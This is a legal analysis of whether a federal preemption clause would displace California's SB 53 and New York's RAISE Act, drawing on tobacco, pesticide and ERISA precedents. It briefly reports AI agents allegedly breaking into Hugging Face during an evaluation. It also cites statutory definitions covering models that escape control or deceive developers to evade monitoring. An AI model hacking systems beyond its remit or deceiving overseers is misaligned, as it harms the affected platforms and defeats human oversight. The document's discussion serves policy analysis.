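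Opponents of disclosure laws can still quote the summary that the Court issued with the *Gobeille* opinion, which calls Vermont's law "direct regulation of a fundamental ERISA function". That phrase makes it hard to argue that reporting duties are not regulation at all. But the function that Vermont regulated was reporting, and the majority did not hold that the state was regulating the operations and prescriptions that the reports described. By the same logic, a duty to report on AI models regulates a company's reporting, and it remains an open question whether it also regulates the models.

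### Cigarette warnings and tobacco ingredients

*Cipollone v. Liggett Group, Inc.* (1992) is useful because the U.S. Supreme Court had to interpret both the original preemption clause in federal cigarette law and the version Congress later rewrote. Rose Cipollone began smoking in 1942 and died of lung cancer in 1984. Her family sued three cigarette companies under New Jersey law, alleging that they had failed to warn her, broken promises in their advertisements and concealed what they knew. The companies argued that the federal law preempted most of these claims.

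The 1965 version barred governments from requiring any "statement relating to smoking and health" in the advertising of properly labeled cigarettes. Seven justices held that it displaced only statutes and agency rules that required particular warnings, not lawsuits for damages. One reason was that Congress had said it wanted to avoid conflicting "regulations". Justice Stevens wrote that this word most naturally refers to "positive enactments", meaning rules that a legislature or agency has adopted.

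In 1969 Congress replaced the earlier wording with a ban on any state "requirement or prohibition based on smoking and health" with respect to cigarette advertising or promotion. Stevens, now writing for four justices, concluded that these words did cover damages claims, because a company can be liable for failing to warn only if it had a legal duty to warn. Justices Scalia and Thomas agreed on that point and would have held all of the family's claims preempted.

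Stevens considered each claim separately and concluded that the clause preempted the claim that advertisements after 1969 should have carried more or clearer warnings. It also preempted the claim that cheerful advertising had neutralized the official warning, because a ban on playing down a danger is the converse of a duty to warn about it. It did not preempt claims about how the companies tested or researched cigarettes, because those were not about advertising.

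The fraud claims survived even where the false statements appeared in advertisements. Stevens thought these claims rested on a general "duty not to deceive" rather than a duty "based on smoking and health". He reasoned that state bans on lying would not create a confusing mix of standards, because they all use the same standard, falsity.

Other justices on both sides attacked this distinction. Justice Blackmun pointed out that one could just as well describe the duty to warn as a general duty to tell consumers about known risks. Justice Scalia thought a fraud claim about the dangers of smoking was obviously based on smoking and health. Justice Stevens conceded that each position had "some conceptual attraction" but said he wanted a fair understanding of what Congress meant, not "theoretical elegance".

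The U.S. Supreme Court upheld this distinction in *Altria Group, Inc. v. Good* (2008), by a vote of five to four, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Cigarette Labeling and Advertising Act and Preemption Revisited*. Smokers had challenged the description of cigarettes as "light" and low-tar under Maine's unfair trade practices law, and the Court let the claim proceed. It held that the phrase "based on smoking and health" describes the state's rule, not a particular use of the rule. A general fraud law is therefore better protected from preemption than a product-specific statute that bans false statements.

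Stevens also gave an example that closely fits reporting laws. He wrote that if a state required cigarette companies to disclose facts about smoking and health to an administrative agency, the clause would not preempt a claim that a company had failed to do so, because disclosure to an agency is not advertising.

Massachusetts enacted a law of that kind in August 1996. It required makers of cigarettes, snuff and chewing tobacco to report each year, brand by brand, the additives in their products and how much nicotine an average consumer would take in. The state health department could publish the information if it had a reasonable scientific basis to think that doing so might reduce health risks. Federal law already required reports on ingredients, but companies could submit them without naming themselves or their brands, and officials had to keep the lists in a locked cabinet.

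The manufacturers sued on the day the law passed. In *Philip Morris Incorporated v. Harshbarger* (1997), the First Circuit rejected their preemption claim, even though the judges assumed that Massachusetts would publish the data as soon as it legally could. The case is the closest thing to a precedent for a state safety-disclosure law, because Massachusetts demanded more detailed information than the federal government did about the same products, and did so to inform the public.

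The decision is only a partial precedent, because the federal clauses were about advertising, promotion and packaging. A report to a health department falls outside those subjects even if reporting is a form of regulation. If Congress had barred state requirements "with respect to tobacco products", the states would have needed a different argument. Public Citizen's *Philip Morris, Inc. v. Reilly* recounts that the First Circuit later held the Massachusetts law to be an unconstitutional taking of property, because publishing the ingredient lists would have exposed trade secrets. A state disclosure law can therefore survive a preemption challenge and still be struck down for requiring companies to reveal trade secrets.

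### Pesticide labels and indirect pressure

Publicity can push a company to improve its product even when no one orders it to. In *Bates et al. v. Dow Agrosciences LLC* (2005), the U.S. Supreme Court considered whether similar pressure, in that case from lawsuits, counts as regulation.

Twenty-nine Texas peanut farmers used a new weedkiller called Strongarm in the 2000 season. Its label recommended it "in all areas where peanuts are grown", but on their alkaline soil it damaged the crop and failed to control the weeds. They sued the manufacturer, Dow, on claims including defective design, careless testing, fraud and breach of warranty. Federal pesticide law bars states from imposing "requirements for labeling or packaging" that add to or differ from the federal ones. The Fifth Circuit held that this clause preempted any claim that would "induce" Dow to change its label if the farmers won,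 and it found that all of their claims would.

The Supreme Court rejected that test. "A requirement is a rule of law that must be obeyed," Stevens wrote, and a verdict that "merely motivates an optional decision" is not one. Judges should examine what the state-law duty requires, not speculate about how a manufacturer will respond to losing a case. A duty to design a reasonably safe weedkiller or test it carefully does not govern the label's wording, so the clause did not preempt those claims. The fraud and failure-to-warn claims did concern the wording, so the Court sent them back for the lower court to decide whether the Texas duties matched the federal ones.

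*Bates* is hard to reconcile at first with the slaughterhouse decision seven years later, which treated a ban on selling meat as a command about slaughterhouse operations. In *Bates*, Stevens wrote that a state could ban the sale of a pesticide because one of its approved uses was unsafe, and that the ban would not be a labeling requirement even if it pushed the manufacturer to rewrite the label.

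The two opinions are consistent if the test is what a company must do to comply. California's slaughterhouses could lawfully sell their meat only if they handled animals as the state required. A pesticide maker facing a ban or a design-defect verdict does not have to change its label. The pesticide statute also expressly lets states regulate sale and use, which further supported Stevens's conclusion. Because the pesticide clause concerns labels and the slaughterhouse clause concerns operations, neither opinion establishes how much indirect pressure a clause about AI models would cover.

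The U.S. Supreme Court's *Monsanto Co. v. Durnell* (2026), the Roundup case, left this part of *Bates* unchanged. Both sides accepted that a duty to put a cancer warning on the label was a labeling requirement, so the majority had no reason to revisit the inducement test. Justice Kavanaugh added in a footnote that a state could still ban a pesticide outright.

### From "relate to" to "regulating"

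"Relate to" is the broadest of the three wordings. Under it, a state law can be preempted even if it requires nothing about the substance of the federally protected activity, as Vermont's was. The Court no longer reads the phrase literally, since almost everything relates to everything else, but it still covers a reporting duty if reporting is central to the federal scheme.

The term "requirement" covers statutes, agency rules and many duties that courts enforce through damages. A compulsory disclosure is plainly a requirement of some kind, so the state has to base its defense on the words that follow "requirement" in the preemption clause. The Texas farmers' design claims survived because they imposed no requirement "for labeling". In the example of disclosure to an agency, the duty escaped preemption because it has nothing to do with advertising.

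"Regulating" is probably the narrowest, but that is an inference, because no court in these disclosure cases had to apply a preemption clause that barred state laws "regulating" a product. The best support is in *Cipollone*, where the discussion of the 1965 cigarette law associated "regulation" with statutes and agency rules, not damages claims. That helps people who sue AI companies under ordinary negligence law more than it helps California or New York, whose AI laws are statutes. Later in the same opinion, Stevens quoted a 1959 labor decision in which the Court said that a state can exert "regulation" through an award of damages as effectively as through an injunction. Companies could cite that passage to argue for a broader, more functional meaning of the word.

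States have a stronger argument based on what the bills say they can't regulate, which is "AI models." A law arguably regulates a product only if it controls the product in some way, and a law can impose a requirement on a company without controlling what it makes. The lawyers' classes in the Kentucky insurance decision weaken this argument somewhat, but those classes were supposed to change the service that clients received, while a disclosure might change only what outsiders know.

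### Publishing, reporting and obeying

California and New York mainly require AI developers to publish a document, report events to the government and obey their own published document. A court could reach different results on each of these duties, as the justices did with the cigarette claims.

A state duty to publish would be at serious risk of preemption under a clause covering laws "relating to" AI models. If the clause instead covered laws "regulating" models, a challenger could object that publicity will pressure a company into changing its model. *Bates* gives the state its best reply, which is that the law does not require the change because the company may respond to criticism or ignore it. The challenger would answer that *Bates* defined "requirement", not "regulating", and that influencing conduct is what regulators do. The state's position would also weaken if the published document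 had to describe tests that the company would not otherwise have run, because the company could not then comply just by publishing what it already knew.

A duty to report an event, such as the theft of a model, imposes less on the product, because the event has already happened and the report does not require the company to release, withhold or alter anything. The Massachusetts tobacco decision and Stevens's agency example both support the state here, although they involved clauses about advertising. The main danger for the state is *Gobeille*. If Congress set up its own system for reporting AI incidents and preempted state laws "related to" it, a state could not save its law by arguing that the law has a different purpose or that a second report costs little to send.

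An AI company's duty to follow its own safety plan is the hardest duty to classify. A state could argue that the company took on this duty itself, as a seller does when it gives an express warranty, which is a promise about its product. Stevens wrote in *Cipollone* that if a cigarette company promised to pay the medical bills of smokers who developed emphysema, the duty to pay would come from the company, not the state. The pesticide decision applied the same idea to a warranty printed on the label itself.

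The analogy is weak in one respect, because those promises were voluntary. Stevens stressed in *Bates* that Texas law did not require Dow to give a warranty or to say anything in particular in it. A state that orders a company to write a safety plan, lists the subjects it must cover and punishes departures from it has done much more than enforce a promise. The state can say it has not dictated how anyone builds a model, but the company must still make commitments.

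Even the argument that a company made its promise voluntarily might fail if the clause preempted liability under state law. In *Cipollone*, Scalia objected that every warranty depends on state law for its force. Stevens replied that Scalia "might be correct" if Congress had preempted "liability" imposed under state law, but it had preempted only requirements and prohibitions.

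## How California and New York came to place duties on developers, 2024 to 2026

California's first attempt to regulate the largest AI models would have required developers to do much more than publish a safety plan. State Senator Scott Wiener's 2024 bill, SB 1047 (the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*), would have prohibited companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage. It would have applied to "covered models", which took more than 10^26 computing operations and more than $100 million to train.

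*SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill's successor, describes the other requirements. Before training a covered model, a developer would have needed cybersecurity safeguards and a way to shut the whole system down. Before release, it would have had to assess whether the model could cause or enable critical harm. An outside auditor would have checked compliance, and a new state Board of Frontier Models could have changed which models the law covered. If a model killed someone or damaged property, the developer could have owed a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train it, or 30% for a repeat offense.

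Most of these duties already fell on developers, and the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described SB 1047 in 2024 as a way to strengthen the weak obligations of AI companies. The bill was still model-centered because a model's size and cost decided whether it applied, and its central prohibition depended on what the model could do. "No unreasonable risk of critical harm" is vaguer than the emission standards in the Los Angeles fleet case, but it is a criterion for a product, so California would have struggled to argue that it was regulating only companies.

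In June 2025, New York's legislature passed a version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act with a similar prohibition. The bill barred "large developers" from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It covered models above both 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing costs, according to *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* by MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation.

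Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He agreed that California should act before a catastrophe, but objected to singling out the largest and most expensive models. "Smaller, specialized models may emerge as equally or even more dangerous," he wrote. He also objected that the bill did not take into account whether a company was using its model in a high-risk setting. A year later he signed SB 53, which has the same 10^26 threshold, so the veto is poor evidence that California had rejected measuring models by computing power.

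### The argument for regulating companies

After the veto, Newsom asked a group led by Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Fei-Fei Li of Stanford to recommend a policy. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Chayes, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2025) called for companies to disclose how they assess and limit risks, and for a system for reporting harmful incidents. It cited the tobacco industry, which had concealed what it knew about lung cancer.

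The report did not recommend a single threshold for deciding whom to regulate. It cited the European Union's AI Act, which presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took 10^25 operations, but lets regulators consider other measures, such as how many businesses use the model. The group wanted lawmakers to be able to replace the measures, as well as adjust the numbers, as the technology changed.

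Three weeks later, the Carnegie Endowment published a more direct argument for regulating companies. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposed that a law should apply to a company based on the company's characteristics rather than those of a particular model. Dean Ball co-wrote the paper before joining the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy.

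Their main example was OpenAI's o1, a 2024 model that improved through reinforcement learning and by using more computing power to answer each question. A much smaller version, o1-mini, almost certainly fell below SB 1047's threshold but outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics. If a company can improve a model without a much larger training run, training compute is a poor measure of how dangerous the model is.

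Computing power is also hard to measure. Developers use existing models to generate training data, and a regulator would have to decide whether the computing power used to generate it counts toward the new model's total. The regulator would also have to decide how to count training runs that fail and restart, and models that might someday keep learning after release. Two states with the same threshold could answer these questions differently, so one might cover a model that the other did not. Companies would also have a reason to arrange their training to keep a model just below the threshold.

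Some dangers come from what a company does or fails to do, rather than from a model's properties. A company might let a foreign government steal a valuable algorithm, or fail to vet an employee who then sabotages its safety systems. It might use several models together in a way that creates a risk none of them poses alone. Ball and Ramakrishnan compared AI companies to banks, whose processes can turn a safe product into a risky one overnight. By contrast, a drug already on the market does not usually become more dangerous because of something its manufacturer does later.

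Their sample statute would cover anyone who spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development of advanced, general-purpose AI. A company might try to split that spending among affiliates, but courts and regulators already have ways to treat related companies as one, and evasion would be easy to notice in an industry with so few leading firms. They had a weaker answer to the possibility that highly dangerous capabilities will spread to companies behind the frontier, conceding that regulating the largest companies might not be enough in that case.

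Ball and Ramakrishnan's paper was about how to regulate well, but its distinction between a law's trigger and its substance is also useful for avoiding federal preemption. If a spending threshold determined who was covered, a state could argue that even the law's trigger was about companies. The threshold would not settle what the duties regulate. Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledged that many of the decisions such a law governs will involve AI models, and that it must address many of the same issues as a model-based law. A company could quote them when arguing that a state law regulates models in practice.

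They also described a hybrid law that could apply to any developer that had trained at least one model with 10^26 operations, then regulate the company's risky activities more generally. They thought this could be "a sensible, intermediate step", though it would keep some drawbacks of a model-based trigger. SB 53 took a similar form less than three months later.

### The laws as enacted

An earlier version of SB 53 already placed duties on developers. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53*, an analysis of that version, describes a bill covering a "large developer" and the risks from its foundation models, with annual outside audits beginning in 2030. Foundation models are general-purpose models of any size trained on broad data.

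Amendments in September 2025 narrowed the bill to meet its opponents' objections. They dropped the audits, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and raised the revenue threshold for the strictest duties from $100 million to $500 million. They also excluded foundation models below the computing threshold, which made the bill more model-centered because most of the bill's duties no longer applied to a company's smaller models. They also removed the attorney general's power to update the definition of a covered developer by regulation.

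Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Anthropic supported it, while the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed it.

In New York, Governor Kathy Hochul signed the June text of the RAISE Act on December 19, 2025. The law firm A&O Shearman wrote at the time that lawmakers had reportedly agreed to make changes she wanted when they returned in January. Hochul signed the amendment on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

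The amendment, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* (2026), repealed the original article and replaced it with one that closely follows California's law. The new article omits the ban on deploying models that create an unreasonable risk. MultiState pointed out that it also does not require outside audits and has no whistleblower protections. The RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, so in early December 2026 only California's law was in force.

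MultiState (2025) suggested that aligned laws in California and New York might better withstand a preemption challenge. Alignment weakens the complaint that companies face conflicting state rules, which may matter in Congress, but it does not change which state laws a preemption clause covers. Illinois has since joined the two states with SB 315. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) counted three states with frontier safety framework statutes by August 2026.

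Lawyers and policy groups have described these laws both as regulating developers and as regulating models, a distinction that matters for preemption. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* says the law "regulates frontier developers". Peltz and Lawrence (2025), in *New York's RAISE Act Is Now Law*, wrote that New York had become a leading state in regulating frontier "models", though they were describing the version Hochul signed in December, before the amendment. Neither description would bind a judge, but both are natural English, so neither side can easily claim that "regulating models" has an obvious ordinary meaning.

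### Who counts as a frontier developer

The two states use nearly identical definitions. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a foundation model whose training used "greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations". The threshold is the total number of these basic arithmetic steps, not the number per second. A frontier developer is "a person who has trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model". A large frontier developer is one whose "annual gross revenues", combined with those of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year.

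The words "has trained" mean that a company remains a frontier developer after its frontier model becomes obsolete. Neither act includes a way to lose that status, although a company can leave the "large" category if its revenue drops. The words "initiated the training of" also cover a company that has begun a large enough training run but has no finished model yet.

The computing total includes fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes the developer makes to an earlier model. This partly answers the objection based on o1, because a company cannot leave the later stages of training out of the total. The total excludes the computing power a finished model uses to answer questions. The statutes do not explicitly address synthetic training data.

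A business that adapts someone else's frontier model generally falls outside both laws. To count as a frontier developer, a person must have used, or intend to use, enough computing power to meet the threshold. The hotel with a booking assistant therefore has no duties under either law, even if it fine-tunes the underlying model on its own records.

The affiliate rule addresses the evasion problem Ball and Ramakrishnan raised. If a high-revenue company puts its AI laboratory in a subsidiary with little income, the parent's revenue still counts.

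New York adds exemptions for academic research at accredited colleges in the state and for a public research computing consortium. It also limits the whole article to "frontier models" that someone develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York. That limit may help the state answer the complaint that it regulates activity outside its borders. It is less helpful in a preemption case, because a challenger could quote the scope provision to argue that the law applies to models.

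### The duties each law imposes

Both acts are severable, so if a court invalidates one provision, the rest can remain in force. A preemption clause might therefore displace some duties and leave others. The table below sorts the duties by what each one applies to.

| What the duty attaches to | What the company must do | Who owes the duty |
|---|---|---|
| Company organization | Protect employees who report serious dangers (California only); file an ownership and contact statement and pay a share of the regulator's costs (New York only) | All frontier developers in California, with extra duties for large ones; large frontier developers in New York |
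| Company documents | Write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework, and review it at least once a year | Large frontier developers |
| Model releases | Publish a transparency report by the time a new or substantially modified frontier model becomes available | All frontier developers, with more detail from large ones |
| Incidents | Report a critical safety incident within 15 days in California or 72 hours in New York, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | All frontier developers |
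| Internal use of models | Send the state summaries of catastrophic risk assessments, normally every three months | Large frontier developers |

#### Company organization

California's whistleblower rules depend less on any particular model than the other duties do. They protect employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. A frontier developer may not retaliate against such an employee for telling the authorities, or certain people inside the company, about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve an AI model that gives expert-level help with weapons such as biological ones, escapes the control of its developer or user,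 or commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight.

A large frontier developer must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel and send the reporting employee monthly updates on its investigation. These rules apply to dangers from any of the developer's foundation models, including those trained with fewer than 10^26 operations.

New York's RAISE Act is unusual in omitting whistleblower protections. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington research institute CSIS, found such protections in most of the frontier AI frameworks it examined.

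New York requires large frontier developers to file a disclosure statement, and California has no equivalent requirement. Under the New York State Senate's text, a large frontier developer may not "develop, deploy, or operate a frontier model" in the state unless it has a current statement on file and has paid its share of the regulator's costs. The developer must identify its major owners, offices and contacts, renew the statement every two years, and update it when the information materially changes. A developer that fails to file can be penalized $1,000 a day.

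The amendment therefore replaced a ban based on a model's danger with one based on missing paperwork. Under a facial test, the new ban is among the provisions most vulnerable to preemption in either law, because it expressly restricts developing and deploying models. It is more likely to survive a functional test, because listing a company's owners doesn't affect its models, just as the janitors' pay in Justice Scalia's example doesn't affect insurance.

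Both states require a company's framework to describe the governance practices that will ensure the company implements the framework. Neither prescribes how companies must arrange their internal management, so their governance duty is mostly to document these practices.

#### Company documents

The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the company identifies dangerous capabilities, reduces the risks, uses outside evaluators, secures model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and decides whether to deploy a model. California requires the company to describe how it "approaches" these subjects, while New York requires it to describe in detail how it "handles" them. If the company materially changes its framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

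The company chooses its own risk thresholds and safeguards. The Assembly committee understood California's bill to require developers to explain "whether and how" they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, without setting any standard for doing so. On that reading, a company could comply by describing limited testing, and the state could argue that it was not ordering any particular test. The statutory text is stricter because it requires the company to explain "how" it approaches each subject and does not mention "whether". A company with no plan for assessing catastrophic risk would find it difficult to write the required document.

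Companies may remove trade secrets from what they publish, along with details whose release would threaten cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe and justify each removal in general terms and keep the full text for five years. These provisions reduce the trade-secret problem that led a court to strike down Massachusetts's tobacco disclosure law.

Both laws also ban materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from frontier models, with a defense for reasonable statements made in good faith. A general fraud law would apply to some of the same statements, and the cigarette cases suggest it would be less likely to be preempted.

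#### Model releases

A smaller frontier developer needs to give only basic information in its transparency report, such as the model's release date, supported languages, intended uses and restrictions on use. A large developer must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the role of outside evaluators and the other steps it took to follow its framework. The company can include all this in a system card, which leading companies already publish with a new model.

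Each new frontier model or substantial modification requires a report, and a company that has not finished it must delay the release or break the law. The duty is so closer to regulating models than the whistleblower rules are, although the state does not approve the report or decide whether the company may release the model. Ball and Ramakrishnan had warned that legislators would struggle to define a "new" model, since companies constantly adjust existing ones. California and New York leave part of this problem to each company, which must explain in its framework how it decides whether a modification is substantial enough to require another report.

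#### Incidents

Stealing a model's weights is a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury, and the same is true of losing control of a model. The definition also covers harm from a catastrophic risk that actually occurs. The only type of incident that requires no harm is a model deceiving its developer to evade controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Deception during an evaluation designed to provoke it does not count.

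California developers report to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering the incident. New York developers report to an office in the Department of Financial Services within 72 hours of determining that an incident has occurred or learning enough to reasonably believe so. When people are in imminent danger, the 24-hour report goes to an appropriate authority, such as the police.

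Both states can let companies follow a federal reporting rule instead of the state's own, if the federal rule is at least substantially equivalent. New York would still require copies of the reports. These provisions reduce duplication, but each state keeps the power to decide whether the federal rule meets that standard. A preemption clause as broad as the one in the Vermont database case might take that power away.

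#### Internal use

A company can use a powerful model for its own research or business without releasing it. Neither state requires a transparency report for such use, but companies must send the state summaries of their risk assessments, which provide some of the missing information. An earlier version of SB 53 would have made companies publish these assessments, but the September amendments required confidential summaries instead. California lets a company choose another reasonable reporting schedule, while New York's regulator must agree to any change.

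The duty applies to "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use. Read alone, those words require a company to pass on assessments it has made, not to conduct new ones. But the company's framework must also describe how it assesses internal use, and the company must follow that framework. Together, the two duties are harder to characterize as mere reporting than either is alone.

### Penalties and the suit against OpenAI

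In California, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation of the main duties, including a company's failure to follow its own framework. New York's maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Private citizens cannot sue under New York's act or for California's civil penalties, though a successful whistleblower can recover attorney's fees.

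These penalty provisions apply only to large frontier developers. A smaller frontier developer must publish basic transparency reports and report incidents, but neither act sets a civil penalty for failing to do so. New York's regulator can write rules and consider additional reporting requirements, so developers' duties there may grow without a new statute. California's Department of Technology can only recommend new definitions to the legislature, and its first recommendations are due by January 1, 2027.

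California's best-known enforcement action against an AI developer concerns events in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. At the end of September, the California Attorney General's Office announced a subpoena to OpenAI in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The state sued on November 16.

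In the opening summary of *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), the California Attorney General's Office accuses OpenAI of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. The summary does not name SB 53. The state's lawsuit calls OpenAI a public nuisance and its safety claims deceptive, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026). The attorney general also accuses the company of stonewalling state investigations, according to Johnson's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (2026).

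Public nuisance is a generally applicable claim that California could bring without any AI statute, so a ruling on that claim alone would do little to show whether SB 53 regulates models. SB 53's incident rules may not cover the break-in, because a cyberattack that injures nobody and causes far less than $1 billion in damage is probably not a critical safety incident unless the agents also deceived OpenAI in the way the statute describes. The law's ban on misleading statements better fits the allegation of deceptive safety claims, and the state could also invoke the framework duty if OpenAI had promised safeguards that it did not use.

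### Three companies and a smaller flagship model

Suppose three companies operate in both states. Company A has annual revenue of $12 billion and has trained a model with 2×10^26 operations. Company B has trained a model with the same number of operations but has annual revenue of $80 million. Company C has annual revenue of $12 billion, but its largest model took 6×10^25 operations to train.

A is a large frontier developer and has every duty in the table. A $1 million penalty would be less than one ten-thousandth of its annual revenue, so A may worry more about publicity than the fine. B is a frontier developer. It must publish basic transparency reports, report incidents and follow California's whistleblower rules, but it does not need a framework and does not have to file an ownership statement in New York. If A bought a controlling stake in B, A's revenue would count toward B's, and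 B would become a large frontier developer too.

C has no duties under either law, although it has as much money as A. If C used another 5×10^25 operations for reinforcement learning on its model, the total would be 1.1×10^26. That would make the model a frontier model and C a large frontier developer, even though C had not started a new model from scratch.

Now suppose that A releases a new flagship model that outperforms its old one but took only 5×10^25 operations to train. A is still a large frontier developer, because it has trained a frontier model and still has the revenue, but the new flagship is not a frontier model. A can release it without a transparency report, and the framework A must publish need not cover it. A also need not summarize assessments of the model's internal use or report incidents involving it, although California encourages developers to report incidents involving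 smaller models. The state's whistleblower rules do cover the new flagship, because they refer to foundation models.

Meanwhile, A must maintain a framework for the older, weaker model. The earlier version of SB 53 covered a large developer's foundation models more generally, so A would not have avoided most of its duties for the flagship this way.

This is close to what has happened at Anthropic. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used less than 10^26 operations in training, including some that advanced the frontier of capabilities. According to a post on the forum LessWrong (backslashN, 2026, *backslashN's Shortform*), Anthropic clarified that the figure includes the later stages of training, which the state laws also count.

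Kaplan said only "most," so some models may be larger, and one reply to the post guessed that Anthropic's most capable ones exceeded the threshold. A single such model would make Anthropic a frontier developer. But for models below the threshold, the transparency reports and incident reports that many people associate with SB 53 would be voluntary. Ball and Ramakrishnan's objection to thresholds based on computing power has become a practical problem within the first year of California's law.

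California and New York therefore regulate developers, but the definition of a developer and most of the duties include a test based on the model. Regulating developers supports the argument that these are laws about companies. The model tests weaken that argument, because a company like A can owe a transparency report for one product and not for another solely because of how it trained them.

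## The 2025 proposal to bar state laws "regulating artificial intelligence models"

In May 2025, four months before SB 53 became law, House Republicans put a ten-year ban on state AI laws into that year's budget bill. The Energy and Commerce Committee released its text on May 11 and approved it on May 14, according to the Center for American Progress, a think tank that opposed the ban. The Markup's *Congress moves to cut off states AI regulations* (2025) reported that the vote was 30 to 24 along party lines and that state lawmakers had considered nearly 600 AI bills that year. The committee's chair, Brett Guthrie, said Congress needed to resolve a patchwork of state rules.

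Section 43201(c) of the bill mentioned models and systems but not the companies that make them. It is therefore the best test of whether a state can protect a law by placing its duties on developers.

### Two versions of the clause

The first draft would have barred states and local governments from enforcing laws "regulating artificial intelligence models, artificial intelligence systems, or automated decision systems" for ten years after enactment. Opponents reprinted it in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Ten Years of Total Immunity*.

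The full House passed the bill on May 22, by 215 votes to 214, after its drafters had changed the clause. AGORA's *One Big Beautiful Bill Act 2025, Section 43201* (2025) reproduces the House version, which covered laws "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" models and systems "entered into interstate commerce" and exempted provisions that carry criminal penalties. According to IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state level AI regulation heads to US Senate*, a committee spokesperson said the changes followed talks with consumer protection groups and would help states enforce laws against child sexual abuse material. That explains the criminal exemption but not the interstate commerce wording, which matters more for SB 53.

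The House text defines an AI model as "a software component of an information system" that uses AI techniques to turn inputs into outputs. It defines an AI system as any tool, hardware or data system that operates even partly by AI, and an automated decision system as one that produces scores, classifications or recommendations that influence or replace human decisions. A frontier model easily fits the definition of an AI model.

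Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, pointed out in *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws* that the clause prohibited states from enforcing laws, not from enacting them. California could still have passed SB 53. But if the clause had covered SB 53 and stayed in the budget bill, which became law on July 4, 2025, the state's attorney general could not have sought penalties until July 2035. Cantwell thought states were unlikely to pass laws they could not enforce.

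In June the Senate committee proposed withholding federal broadband money from states that regulated AI. The proposal kept most of the House wording but dropped the criminal exemption, according to *Federal Preemption of AI Regulation* (Haykel, 2025), an analysis for Americans for Responsible Innovation. On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill (Hung, 2026, *State Autonomy in AI Governance*). Similar wording returned that September in the *American Artificial Intelligence Leadership and Uniformity Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025), a bill to suspend some state laws restricting "artificial intelligence models and systems engaged in interstate commerce".

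### What the exceptions saved

The House version had two exceptions. The simpler one let states enforce any provision to the extent that violating it carries a criminal penalty.

A state law had to meet three conditions to qualify for the other exception. First, its main purpose and effect had to be to facilitate AI, for example by removing legal obstacles or speeding up permits. Second, it could not place any substantive requirement on AI models or systems, including requirements on design, performance, data handling, documentation, civil liability, taxes or fees, unless federal law imposed the requirement or a "generally applicable law" imposed it in the same manner on comparable non-AI technology. Third, any fee or bond had to be reasonable, based on cost, and the same for AI as for comparable technology.

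The drafters joined these conditions with "and", so the exception, read literally, saved only laws that already favored AI. An ordinary fraud or negligence statute would not qualify. Many people discussing the bill treated the conditions as separate exceptions. Haykel, for example, listed generally applicable laws as their own category. IAPP reported that Representative Jay Obernolte told a House hearing that states would remain free to use consumer protection laws that do not target AI specifically. The Supreme Court's very literal reading of the Puerto Rico bankruptcy amendment suggests that it was risky to assume the conditions were separate. But a fraud statute that never mentions AI might not have needed an exception, because it is hard to describe as a law regulating AI models.

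Neither exception would have protected SB 53 or the RAISE Act. Both laws require documents, neither is meant to speed up the adoption of AI, and their penalties are civil. Under the criminal exception, however, if California had made it a misdemeanor to release a frontier model without a transparency report, it could probably have enforced that provision throughout the ten years. The proposal was meant to reduce regulation, but this exception would have given states a reason to replace fines with prosecutions.

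### Why SB 53 is probably not "generally applicable"

Even if a judge treated generally applicable laws as a separate exception, SB 53 would probably not qualify. In *AI Preemption and "Generally Applicable" Laws*, a commentary for the legal research group LawAI, Bullock (2025) wrote that the phrase is supposed to describe a law that does not single out AI, and that little else about it is certain. Bullock expects that a court would not consider SB 53 generally applicable because it imposes its requirements specifically on AI companies. The RAISE Act has the same problem because its requirements also apply specifically to AI companies.

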